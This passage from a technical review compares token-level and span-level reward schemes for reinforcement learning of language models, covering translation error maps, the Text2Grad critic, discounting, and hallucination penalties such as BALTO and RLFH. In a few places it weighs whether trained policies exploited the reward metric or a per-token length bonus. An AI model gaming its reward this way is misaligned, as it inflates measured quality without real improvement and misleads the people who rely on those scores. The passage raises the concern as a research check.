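| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 45.44 | 85.87 | 71.58 |
| New map | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 46.58 | 87.17 | 72.80 |
| Reversed new map | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 45.89 | 85.90 | 71.79 |

With the standard MQM weights, reinforcement learning did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on human translations. Only the new map clearly helped, and the reversed MQM map made results substantially worse.

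One problem with the standard weights is that MQM applies them once per error, whereas this method applies them once per token. A critical error ten tokens long therefore receives a penalty of 250 points, as much as 250 one-token minor errors. The weight of 25 for a critical error is also higher than xCOMET's own weight of 10. Freitag and colleagues had reserved 25 for segments that were entirely garbled.

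Ramos and colleagues attribute the results to smoothness, arguing that gradual steps between reward values keep learning stable and abrupt ones disrupt it. This explanation fits the failure of the reversed MQM map. But the reversed new map has steps of the same sizes as the new map (1, 2 and 4 points), and it did about as well as fine-tuning alone.

Besides the smoothness, the new map changes the relative penalties for errors. Subtracting 8 from all its values gives 0, −4, −6 and −7, which ranks translations of equal length in the same order. On this scale, the penalty for a major error is only one and a half times that for a minor one, instead of five times. The 8 points act as a bonus for every token. If rewards add up over the translation, an error-free version of 30 tokens gets 240 points and one of 20 tokens gets 160, so the map favors longer translations. The reversed map favors shorter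 ones. Ramos and colleagues expect clipping to limit this bias, but clipping only restricts the size of each update and leaves the incentive in place. BLEU falls when a translation is padded with extra words, so its rise suggests that the policy didn't exploit the bonus much. However, testing five maps on one language pair isn't enough to tell whether the milder severity ratios, the size of the rewards or the bonus made the difference.

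### Sentence rewards against token rewards

The main experiments used three policies: NLLB, a dedicated translation model with 1.3 billion parameters; TowerInstruct 7B, a language model specialized for translation; and Gemma 2 9B, a general-purpose language model. NLLB trained on IWSLT17, a set of 242,000 English–French examples, and on WMT18, a much larger English–German set. The other two trained only on WMT18. Tower's original training data included the WMT18 test set, so the comparison across models uses the newer WMT24 test set.

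The fairest comparison is between two versions trained with PPO on rewards from xCOMET's error spans. One combines the spans into a score for the sentence, and the other applies the rewards to the marked tokens. The table shows the change from the sentence version to the token version.

| Test and policy | BLEU | xCOMET | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT18 English→German, NLLB | 43.03 → 42.63 | 95.50 → 96.18 | 72.40 → 75.16 |
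| WMT18 German→English, NLLB | 45.55 → 45.71 | 95.17 → 96.02 | 74.11 → 74.42 |
| IWSLT17 English→French, NLLB | 45.76 → 46.58 | 91.68 → 92.17 | 71.77 → 72.80 |
| IWSLT17 French→English, NLLB | 48.61 → 49.06 | 95.53 → 95.27 | 73.56 → 74.74 |
| WMT24 English→German, NLLB | 37.14 → 39.42 | 83.30 → 83.60 | 57.50 → 60.70 |
| WMT24 English→German, Tower | 45.58 → 46.92 | 90.20 → 91.90 | 69.70 → 71.20 |
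| WMT24 English→German, Gemma 2 | 35.98 → 36.90 | 87.10 → 88.10 | 65.70 → 66.90 |

The xCOMET gains should be read with the most caution, because xCOMET supplied the reward. COMETKiwi also rose in all seven rows, and BLEU rose in six. In five rows COMETKiwi rose by more than xCOMET, which would be unexpected if the policies had only learned to exploit xCOMET. COMETKiwi isn't fully independent, because xCOMET borrows its architecture and the two may make the same mistakes. BLEU is independent but crude. Together, the two metrics make it unlikely that the policies improved only on the reward.

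With token rewards, the character-overlap metric chrF fell by about 7 points on the two French tests, while BLEU rose. Ramos and colleagues suggest that token rewards may sacrifice character-level accuracy, but this explanation is less convincing because chrF held steady or rose on the German tests. In the comparison of severity maps, chrF also fell by 7 points with the standard MQM map, while every other metric barely changed. These drops seem more likely to come from a difference in how those runs were formatted or scored than from worse French.

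The table also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from placing the penalties on the marked words. Ramos and colleagues describe the pooled reward as a weighted average of the token severities, but they label it with xCOMET's MQM score, which uses weights of 1, 5 and 10. If that label is right, the token reward differs from the pooled one in its weights as well as its placement. On English-to-French, token rewards with the standard MQM weights scored 85.97 on COMET22, compared with 86.08 for the pooled reward, so placement brought no gain there until the weights changed too.

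The researchers also built token rewards from BLEU, by scoring the unfinished translation as it grew. For Tower on WMT24, these did no better than a single BLEU reward for the whole sentence (72.22 against 72.26 on COMET22), so frequent rewards don't help much unless they are informative. The benefit of token rewards also depended on the algorithm. On English-to-French, token rewards improved COMET22 by 1.1 points over pooled rewards with PPO, but by only 0.2 with REINFORCE. This may be because PPO can assign some of the penalty for an error to the words before it, though PPO also limits its updates in ways that REINFORCE doesn't.

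The results of human evaluation were mixed. Two professional translators scored 200 of NLLB's WMT18 English-to-German translations on a scale from 0 to 100. This time the sentence-level version used xCOMET's ordinary score.

| Training | First translator | Second translator |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Sentence rewards | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Token rewards | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

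In the translators' evaluation, both kinds of reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning, but token rewards had no advantage over sentence rewards. COMETKiwi had put token rewards 2.3 points ahead on the full test, so at least on this test, the metric showed an improvement that the translators did not see.

The second human evaluation compared Tower's translations on WMT24, using 50 texts from each of several length bands. Translations trained with token rewards averaged 82.6, which was 2.3 points higher than with sentence rewards. They scored higher in every band, with clearer gains on longer texts, and COMET22 showed a similar pattern. This would be expected if the benefit comes from credit assignment, because a single score has to cover more words in a longer text. The tie on WMT18 could be due to its mostly shorter sequences, but the two evaluations also used different policies.

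Ramos and colleagues count training stability as a further benefit, because the average reward rose more steadily with token rewards. The reward curves are weak evidence for this, since the two rewards have different scales and clipping, and an average over many token rewards will tend to look smoother than an average over a few sentence scores.

### Human marks without a critic

A month before Ramos and colleagues posted their paper, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained directly on the reviewers' marks. Their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), uses no critic and no reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes a model on other systems' translations and lowers the probability of each marked span with the loss

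$$-|w|\,\log\left(1 - \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $w$ is the severity weight: 0.1, 1 or 5. The loss applies to the probability of the whole span, so the model can learn which tokens in it to avoid. If a translation wrongly says "disguise", split into "dis" and "guise", the mistake lies in starting the word. After "dis", "guise" is a perfectly good continuation.

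TWA treats correct words before the first error as good examples and ignores correct words after it, because they follow a context that the model should learn not to produce. On English-to-German, ignoring these later words brought the largest gain of any component after the initial fine-tuning, but on Chinese-to-English it made no clear difference.

Another version penalized the entire translation if it contained any error. Both versions trained a 602-million-parameter model on the same translations and references. On MetricX, a learned metric where lower is better, marking the spans improved the English-to-German score from 3.16 to 2.88. The Chinese-to-English score barely changed, from 3.99 to 3.97. At least for German, this is cleaner evidence for localization than the xCOMET experiments, because people marked the errors and no critic served as the reward. It also shows that the standard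 weights can work in training, although TWA uses a different kind of loss and caps the weight of 25 at 5.

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues had reason to avoid model critics. When they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro human-marked examples and asked it to annotate their model's translations, only 14 percent of the text it marked was faulty, and it found 29 percent of the faulty text.

### Stronger translation models

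The largest system to adopt span rewards is TranslateGemma, a family of open models from Google with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the approach is in the spirit of Ramos and colleagues' work. The critic is a version of Gemma 3 27B that Google fine-tuned on MQM marks. It works in the style of AutoMQM, a method introduced in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), which has language models list translation errors and then scores them with the MQM weights. A second critic marks phrases that a native speaker wouldn't use.

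TranslateGemma keeps the default MQM weights. The training procedure adds the token-level advantages to advantages from whole-translation scores, then normalizes the total across the batch. A clean translation can therefore still earn credit, and a severe mark is less likely to outweigh everything else. This may be why Google could keep the weights that failed for Ramos and colleagues, but most of the improvement may also have come from the other rewards.

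Professional translators compared the 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma with the original Gemma 3 of the same size on ten language pairs. TranslateGemma made fewer or milder errors on seven. On English-to-Marathi, its MQM error score was 3.1, down from 4.7 for Gemma 3. The two models scored about the same on the two pairs translating into German, and TranslateGemma was worse on Japanese-to-English (13.4 against 11.6) because it mistranslated more names. TranslateGemma also had extra fine-tuning and rewards for whole translations, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the span rewards contributed.

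Other developers use error marks without penalizing individual tokens. In Tencent's *Hy-MT2* (2026), a language-model judge starts from 100 and deducts 10 to 20 points for each major error and 2 to 5 for each minor one. GRPO then receives a single reward based on the total, which contains no information about which words lost points.

In Cohere's *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) have a judge mark the errors in the policy's draft and another model repair them, repeating both steps until no major error remains, for at most ten rounds. The draft and the repaired version then form a pair for direct preference optimization, which makes the better text more likely relative to the worse one. The two versions are identical up to the first repair, so the contributions of the words before it cancel and the training signal starts at the error. The pair also supplies the corrected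 words, which a penalty does not. *MT-RewardTree* (2025) similarly builds preference pairs from two translations with the same beginning.

This step raised Cohere's quality score from 76.2 to 80.1. The next step, online reinforcement learning with a language-model judge, left the score at 80.0 because gains in accuracy came with losses in a few languages that the judge handled poorly. The comparison shows that a localized mark can be useful without becoming a token penalty. It isn't evidence against span rewards, because Kocmi and colleagues don't describe the judge's reward as token-level, and the second method started from a stronger model.

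Errors also become harder for critics to find as translations improve, because the remaining ones are subtler. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) addresses this with a five-level severity scale, whose lowest level covers flaws that some translators wouldn't call mistakes. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tested several automatic evaluators against annotations on this scale. One, MQM-AE, found 22 percent of the errors and 43 percent of the severe ones, and 54 percent of its marks were right. Under Ramos and colleagues' new map, each missed error would earn the full 8 points, the same as a correct translation.

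More human marks may not fix this. When Kocmi and colleagues trained their model to detect errors using only human labels, it barely improved, and they suspect the labels were inconsistent. In *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, Lyu, Song and Qu (2026) had a language model generate labels, and error detectors trained on those labels located errors better than detectors trained on human marks.

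## A trained critic that explains its marks

Translation researchers could train a critic on years of human marks, but few other tasks have such records. For summaries, code and answers to open questions, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o produce the marks and then trained a much smaller model to imitate it. Their system, Text2Grad, trains its critic on thousands of examples, whereas RELC gives its critic three in a prompt. Text2Grad's critic also writes a short critique of the answer before marking it, which RELC's does not.

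### The critique and the phrase lists

GPT-4o reads the prompt and an answer, reasons about the answer's quality, writes a one-paragraph critique, and then lists good and poor phrases that the critique supports. For summaries, it may list at most two of each. As with RELC, a program turns the lists into token rewards of +1, −1 and 0. About 30 percent of tokens get a mark, and the median poor phrase in a summary is six tokens long.

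The summary prompt also allows accurate phrases to be marked as poor if they are "less important and replaceable with more critical content". Omissions can therefore affect the token rewards, which they couldn't in translation. In one example, the summary of a writer's post about an unpublished novel leaves out the writer's fear of rejection. GPT-4o's critique identifies the omission and lists "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor phrases. Both may be accurate. The penalty makes them less likely, but it doesn't indicate that the fear of rejection is missing.

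For code, GPT-4o's input also includes whether the program passed its tests and, if it failed, the failing test and error output. The trained critic gets only the problem and the program, so it has to infer from the code what GPT-4o could partly get from the test results.

The critic is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned to reproduce GPT-4o's critique $c$ followed by its phrase lists $m$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training maximizes

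$$p_\phi(c, m \mid x, y) = p_\phi(c \mid x, y)\; p_\phi(m \mid x, y, c)$$

where $\phi$ is the critic's parameters. The second factor means that the marks depend on the critique. A sound critique can lead the critic to the right phrase, and a mistaken one can lead it to the wrong phrase. The policies in the main experiments are also Llama models with 8 billion parameters, so the critic is no larger than the model it corrects.

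### A parenthesis-matching program, from mark to update

In one example, the policy has to write a program for the coding problem *match_parens*, which checks whether two strings of parentheses can be joined in some order to give a balanced string. For ")" and "(" the answer is yes, because putting the second string first gives "()". The policy's first program loops over the first string, `lst[0]`, and never tries either joined string.

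Under ordinary PPO, the program gets a score of −2, which doesn't show where the bug is. After several updates, the policy still leaves out both checks. Text2Grad's critic outputs a critique that the code "fails to check" the two joined strings and quotes the loop beginning `for char in lst[0]`. Each token in the loop gets −1, and the rest of the program gets positive rewards. Wang and colleagues report that after a single update, the policy rewrote only the highlighted lines and the new function passed every test.

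The critique nearly states the fix, but the update uses only the numbers, so the policy has to generate the two checks without seeing the critique's text. PPO also changes probabilities in small steps, so if one update was enough, the policy was probably already close to writing the correct version. A later paper, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, instead studies the feedback text itself as a training signal in multi-turn tasks.

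The system is less surgical than the example suggests. Wang and colleagues define their "natural language gradient" by multiplying each token's gradient by its mark:

$$\sum_t m_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad m_t \in \{-1, 0, +1\}$$

This formula would leave unmarked tokens alone, as in scheme (c) of the revenue example. In training, however, the marks are used as PPO rewards, so a mark on the faulty loop can also count against the code written before it. Training also penalizes drift from the starting model.

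### How accurate the marks are

The researchers compared the trained critic's marks with GPT-4o's, token by token. Precision is the share of the critic's marks that GPT-4o also made, and recall is the share of GPT-4o's marks that the critic reproduced. They also asked three people with relevant expertise to judge 100 examples per task.

| Task | Good tokens: precision / recall | Poor tokens: precision / recall | Approved by people |
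|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.43 | 86% |
| Open questions | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.22 | 82% |
| Code | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 94% |

For every 100 code tokens that GPT-4o penalized, the critic penalized 71 of them and about 14 others. On open questions, it penalized only 22 per 100 and about 26 others, so more than half of its penalties fell on tokens that GPT-4o had not penalized. The critic also marked fewer phrases as poor on open questions, 528 against GPT-4o's 812, and only 167 of its phrases exactly matched GPT-4o's.

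The human approval rates look much better because they measure something easier. Annotators judged whether the critic's marks were correct and whether its critique justified them. A missed error doesn't necessarily count against the critic in this test, and a persuasive critique may make a doubtful mark look reasonable. The comparison with GPT-4o, though, is somewhat harsh, because most answers to open questions have several weak points and two good reviewers may reasonably pick different ones.

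Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, because a false penalty pushes the policy away from good text while a missed error only leaves a token without a reward. But when errors are rare, low precision does less harm than it seems to. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in answers to open questions are faulty and GPT-4o's marks are correct. A critic with the accuracy in the table then penalizes 22 percent of faulty tokens and about 3 percent of the rest. These penalties average −0.22 per faulty token and −0.03 per sound one, so training still favors sound text even though most penalties are false. Perfect precision would widen the gap only from 0.19 to 0.22, while doubling the recall at the same precision would widen it to 0.38.

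That calculation assumes the false marks are scattered at random. If they cluster on one kind of phrase, the policy can learn to avoid that kind of phrase. The critic can also list a faulty phrase as good, and training then reinforces the error. This is a real possibility on open questions, where about a third of the tokens the critic rewards are ones GPT-4o had left neutral or marked as poor.

### Results against PPO

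Text2Grad beat PPO on all three tasks. The table includes a version in which GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning or writing a critique. For summaries, the starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

| Measure | Starting model | PPO | Text2Grad without reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code, average pass rate on first attempt | 61.1% | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
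| Open questions, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| Open questions, MT-Bench | 6.87 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

Most of the gain on code comes from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and its stricter version, MBPP+, where the pass rate rose from 55.8 to 61.6 percent. On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, it rose from 61.0 to 61.6 percent, a gain of one problem. The paper's text puts the HumanEval+ gain at 3.6 points. It also puts the ROUGE-L gain on summaries at 6.7 points, but the paper's table shows 2.9.

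The ROUGE-L result is encouraging because neither method trained on ROUGE-L. With RELC, overlap with human summaries fell as the preference score rose, whereas here overlap rose. But overlap is a limited measure of quality. GPT-4o, which produced the critic's training marks, scores only 0.203, so much of the score must reflect length and style. Text2Grad also had a 12 percent gain in win rate over PPO with GPT-4 as the judge, though GPT-4 is closely related to the model that produced the training marks.

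Text2Grad converged 22 percent faster than PPO on summaries. Each training step took about 11 percent longer, so if the 22 percent refers to steps, it converged in about 13 percent less time.

The gains also appeared with a policy from another model family, Mistral 7B. Its average pass rate on code was 42.4 percent with PPO and 45.3 percent with Text2Grad. Its AlpacaEval score was 19.6 with PPO and 29.4 with Text2Grad, but PPO was a weak baseline there, since direct preference optimization reached 26.2.

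It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from locating errors, because PPO and Text2Grad learned from different judgments. PPO's reward model trained on the datasets' existing preferences for summaries and open questions, and on pairs of passing and failing programs for code. Text2Grad's critic trained on GPT-4o's detailed critiques, which contain more information than a preference between two answers. As with RELC, the missing control is a run that gives PPO the sum of the critic's marks at the end.

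Wang and colleagues also trained a process reward model on GPT-4o's verdicts about whole clauses or sentences in summaries and about statements or blocks in code. PPO with this model scored 0.254 on summaries and 60.3 percent on code, worse than PPO with a single score. These two comparisons suggest that GPT-4o's judgment is not enough by itself, even when it is given part by part. The evidence is limited because the process labels were also narrower, and for summaries they covered only factual agreement with a reference summary.

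The second comparison replaces GPT-4o's feedback on summaries with feedback from people, converted from phrases to tokens in the same way. The policy reached a ROUGE-L of 0.286 with human feedback, compared with 0.291 with GPT-4o and 0.262 with PPO. Human feedback produced 0.024 of the 0.029 gain over PPO, so the method doesn't depend on knowledge that only GPT-4o has. The remaining difference of 0.005 is too small to support the researchers' suggestion that GPT-4o's reasoned marks are more precise than human ones.

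### Reasoning first, and marking less

On code, the critic helped only when it included the reasoning step. Without it, the policy's pass rate was 59.2 percent, lower than before reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, the version without reasoning improved on the starting model but did worse than PPO. On summaries, it still beat PPO.

These runs also provide the best support for favoring precision. On code, training the critic without reasoning raised its recall on poor tokens from 0.71 to 0.78 but lowered its precision from 0.84 to 0.75. For every 100 tokens that GPT-4o penalized, the critic caught 7 more, but its false penalties rose from about 14 to 26. On open questions, leaving out the reasoning likewise raised recall from 0.22 to 0.35, lowered precision from 0.46 to 0.40 and produced a worse policy. If false marks were scattered at random, the extra recall should have outweighed the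 lost precision, so these false marks may have been systematic. The comparison is confounded, though, because leaving out the reasoning also changed which phrases GPT-4o chose. On summaries, the policy improved with reasoning even though the precision of the good marks fell from 0.63 to 0.58.

Marking more of the text did not help either. When every token was labeled, about 70 percent got a nonzero reward, most of them verbs and function words. The resulting policy had a ROUGE-L of 0.196, almost the same as the 0.195 before reinforcement learning, and the labels used six to eight times as many annotation tokens. A reward on "the" or "was" has little to do with whether a summary is good, and it adds noise to the advantages of the words around it.

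The distribution of the penalty within a phrase also seemed to matter. One variant gave nouns and verbs the full reward and other words a fifth of it, and scored 0.237. Another started at full strength and declined steadily to a tenth, so a four-token phrase would get −1, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.1. It scored 0.253. Both scores were below PPO's. The second variant assumes that the first wrong token causes the rest, which is plausible because the error in the mistranslation "disguise" lay in starting the word. Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to mistakes in classifying words and the second to noisier advantages. A simpler explanation is that both variants shrink the total reward. The four tokens add up to −2.2 instead of −4, while the penalty for drifting from the starting model stays the same. A fair comparison would rescale the marks so that the totals matched.

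### Discounting and early errors

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the gains. They calculate that token-level rewards can give an early error nearly three times the weight it would have under a single score at the end. The calculation compares a better answer with a worse one. Let $\Delta r_k$ be the difference between their rewards at token $k$, and let $T$ be the last token. If the value function's predictions are the same for both answers, the difference in advantage at token $t$ is

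$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\Delta r_k \quad\text{with token rewards,} \qquad (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\sum_{k=t}^{T}\Delta r_k \quad\text{with one final score.}$$

Dividing the weight on $\Delta r_k$ in the first expression by its weight in the second gives $(\gamma\lambda)^{-(T-k)}$. The result depends entirely on $\gamma\lambda$ and the distance from the end:

| $\gamma\lambda$ | Error 20 tokens before the end | Error 200 tokens before the end |
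|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.8 | about 28,500 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 2.8 is correct for 0.95 and 20 tokens, but it measures how much the final score shrinks as it propagates back through those tokens. The mark itself is no more informative. Setting both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 removes this shrinkage without any critic.

A $\lambda$ of 0.95 is realistic. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a common default for language models, and NVIDIA's documentation uses it with $\gamma = 1$ in an example of PPO training on mathematics. According to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), setting $\gamma$ to 1 is common because it avoids penalizing long answers, which leaves $\lambda$ to control the decay. But the default $\lambda$ works poorly for long answers. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*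 (2025) traces it to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate along the way, and recommends a $\lambda$ of 1 for training the value function when a language model gets only a final score.

Values of $\lambda$ slightly below 1 can still be useful for the policy. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), whose title uses "critic" for the value function, compared three settings. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but its performance on held-out problems then declined. With $\lambda = 1$, it avoided the decline but learned more slowly. The best compromise was $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.4L)$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, which leaves the first token about 8 percent of the final signal whatever the length. *Le Critique* (2026) tested 0.999888, which preserves 40 percent over 8,192 tokens, and points out that several earlier studies compared $\lambda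 = 1$ only with values low enough to drown out the final reward.

This matters for the comparison between Text2Grad and PPO. The paper's tables of training settings don't list $\gamma$ or $\lambda$, but its theory section gives 0.95 as typical. Answers to the open questions average about 276 tokens, so at 0.95 less than a millionth of the final score would reach the first token directly. A good value function can make up for this, because its prediction drops as soon as an error appears, but the derivation ignores that effect by holding the predictions constant. If PPO did use 0.95 with a poor value function, a different $\lambda$ would have removed some of Text2Grad's advantage on long answers.

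Marks still have an advantage when nothing fades. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the advantages of neighboring tokens differ by

$$A_t - A_{t+1} = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When the only reward is a final score, $r_t$ is 0 everywhere before the last token. The value function alone must then distinguish a faulty step from those around it, and it may be very bad at this. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested value functions on mathematical solutions with a final reward of 0 or 1. They sampled continuations from several points in each solution to estimate how the chance of success changed, then checked whether the value function had predicted the direction of each change. It was right 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint they evaluated and 45.9 percent at the last, about as good as a coin toss. In one solution, the false claim that $x = 0$ was the only answer reduced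 the estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the value function predicted a rise of almost 4.

Wang, Li and colleagues improved the predictions by computing them from a contribution for each token. With the policy held fixed, this raised accuracy only from 50.7 to 52.7 percent, but PPO with the new value function improved average mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models. If better credit assignment explains these gains, even slightly better information about where a solution goes wrong may be valuable.

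A mark provides such information directly, by setting $r_t = -1$ at the error whatever the value function predicts. As in scheme (b) of the revenue example, the text after the error is then not penalized for it, even without the value function. The value function is still needed to keep the text before the error from being penalized. That should also be easier than with a final score, because the value function no longer has to detect each error on its own and include it in its predictions until the end of the answer.

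## Penalizing unsupported facts at the wrong word

Text2Grad's critic was least accurate on open questions, where two good reviewers may pick different faults. The standard is clearer when an answer must rest on supplied documents, because a critic can compare each claim with the text. *BALTO*, from June 2026, trains models for this kind of task and treats a claim as a *hallucination* if the documents contradict it or don't contain it, even if the claim is true.

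Li and colleagues first measured how hallucinations are distributed. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, write eight answers to each question in FinLLM-Eval, a financial benchmark. Unsupported tokens were sparse, with a median of 1.87 percent and the 2.77 percent average given earlier. Yet 94.7 percent of the groups of eight contained at least one faulty answer, and groups with five or more faulty answers accounted for 76.6 percent of all hallucinations. A reward of 1 for a clean answer and 0 for a faulty one works poorly here, because GRPO gets no signal when all eight answers are faulty.

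### From claims to balanced advantages

BALTO's critic is a general-purpose language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with a detailed prompt. In a single call, it extracts every sentence with checkable information, finds the matching passage in the documents, judges the sentence correct or incorrect, and copies out the smallest part that is wrong. Asking for the exact words adds little work, because the critic has to find the error anyway to judge the claim.

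A program then sorts the tokens into three groups. Tokens in the quoted errors are wrong, tokens in supported claims are supported, and everything else is neutral, including the correct words inside a false claim. With $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ supported ones, the advantages are

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{wrong} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{supported} \\ 0 & \text{neutral} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer has 3 wrong tokens and 30 supported ones. Each wrong token gets −1 and each supported token gets 3/30, or 0.1, so the penalties and rewards cancel. GRPO's clipped objective then uses these numbers directly, as in scheme (c) of the revenue example, and averages over the 33 labeled tokens. The answer's advantage no longer depends on the other seven answers, so a group in which every answer is faulty still provides a signal.

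If an answer has no wrong tokens, every advantage is 0. Li and colleagues chose this so that the policy couldn't earn rewards by padding clean answers with safe facts. But it also means a clean answer with two facts does as well as one with twenty.

They describe balancing as moving probability from unsupported to supported content. This is only loosely true, because each position has its own probabilities. Penalizing "11.4" shifts probability only to other words at that position, and rewarding supported statements elsewhere in the answer is a separate change. The two changes needn't be equal in size, since a token's probability can hardly rise if it is already 99 percent.

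### Fixed rewards per statement

BALTO's positive advantages depend on how many errors an answer contains. RLFH, an earlier method from *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), gives each fact a fixed reward instead. The policy acts as its own critic. It splits its answer into single facts, compares each one with passages from Wikipedia, and rates the fact's importance from 1 to 5. The passages can contradict a false date that the model learned as true, which RELC's self-critique could not have caught.

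Each fact gets a truth reward at its last token, and each sentence gets a reward for being informative:

$$r_{\text{truth}} = f(\text{verdict})\,|g(\text{importance})|, \qquad r_{\text{info}} = 1.2\,\log\left(1+\max\left(-0.9,\ \textstyle\sum g\right)\right)$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, $f$ is 0.45 for a correct fact, −1 for one that the passages neither confirm nor contradict, and −1.7 for a wrong one. The weight $g$ is 1 for a fact with an importance of 4. Because of the logarithm, each additional fact in a sentence adds less.

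These numbers determine how much guessing the training rewards. A sentence with one fact of importance 4 earns an informativeness reward of 0.83 whether or not the fact is true, so its total reward is 1.28 if the fact is right and −0.87 if it is wrong. Its average reward is positive when the fact has more than a 40 percent chance of being right. The values for Llama 3.1 8B are stricter, at 0.2 for a correct fact and −2.2 for a wrong one before the informativeness reward is added, which raises the threshold to 57 percent.

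Wen and colleagues also ran the control missing for RELC and Text2Grad. They either combined the same kind of feedback into one value for the whole answer or placed it at the end of each sentence or each fact. The scores below are the average share of an answer's facts that are correct, over three benchmarks.

| Placement of the feedback | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.638 | 0.639 |
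| One value for the answer | 0.651 | 0.647 |
| End of each sentence | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| End of each fact | 0.668 | 0.686 |

Placement accounts for more than half of the gain with Qwen and most of it with Llama. The answers were scored by Qwen2.5-72B, a different model from the training judge, so the gain can't simply come from overfitting to that judge. But training used PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, so some of the gain may come from the decay of the single final reward.

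The gain can also come from saying less. Qwen's correct facts per answer fell from 9.13 to 7.30 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Qwen also answered only 59 percent of requests for biographies, down from 73 percent. Llama's correct facts per answer on HotpotQA instead rose from 4.57 to 6.23, while its wrong ones fell from 2.44 to 2.10. When training used one value for the whole answer, Llama's correct facts fell to 3.61.

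### Flipping an answer's advantage

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) wanted to stop reasoning models from inventing facts while reasoning. They found that DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, did much worse than DeepSeek-V3 at telling true answers from false ones. Their method, FSPO, uses a small verification model to compare each sentence with the evidence. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the whole output is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. GRPO turns this reward into a single advantage, and FSPO then flips the advantage's sign for any sentence whose score has the opposite sign.

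For example, in an output with an advantage of +0.8, contradicted sentences get −0.8 and the rest keep +0.8. In an output with an advantage of −0.8, supported sentences get +0.8 and the rest keep −0.8. Neutral remarks such as "Wait" also keep −0.8, so they are penalized only because they appear in a bad output.

The size of each penalty still depends on the whole output. A contradicted sentence gets almost no penalty in a nearly average output, but a large one in an unusually good or bad output. If the advantage is exactly 0, it stays 0 for every sentence, so under Li and Ng's own rule, a supported or contradicted sentence does not always produce a nonzero gradient, as they argue it does. An advantage of exactly 0 should be less common than with right-or-wrong rewards, though, because the verdicts also count towards the reward.

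FSPO learned faster and reached higher accuracy than GRPO with the same combined reward, both in mathematics and on HaluEval-QA. This comparison isolates the effect of the flipped signs quite well. But on HaluEval-QA the model only judges which of two candidate answers is correct, so that result is weak evidence about what the policy invents when it writes.

### Two theorems on noise and signal

Li and colleagues support BALTO with two theorems that compare it with GRPO. In the first, $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens. The theorem assumes that, once the reward and token labels are fixed, the covariance of any two gradients is $\rho_{ij}\Sigma$, with the same matrix $\Sigma$ for all tokens. It also assumes that the average correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between different tokens is not negative. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the trace of $\Sigma$, the variances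 of the two updates then satisfy

$$V_{\text{GRPO}} \ge T\sigma^2, \qquad V_{\text{BALTO}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}\left[(N^-)^2\right]\sigma^2.$$

BALTO is therefore less noisy whenever $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]$ is below $T$. With 3 wrong tokens in every answer, this holds for any answer longer than 36 tokens. But the bound grows with the square of the number of errors. If 2.77 percent of tokens are wrong, as in the average financial answer, the condition fails beyond about 325 tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens would have about 28 wrong ones and a bound of roughly 3,100, about three times the answer's length. BALTO may still be less noisy at that length, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

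The theorem covers only the variance that remains when the reward and labels are fixed, before clipping and dividing by length. Lower variance isn't necessarily better, because shrinking every weight reduces both the noise and the signal. On RAGTruth, another benchmark, the average gradient norm was 0.020 with BALTO and between 0.145 and 0.214 with the other reinforcement-learning methods. BALTO's weights are already small, with an average size of 0.18 in the example with 33 labeled tokens, whereas GRPO's advantages are typically around 1.

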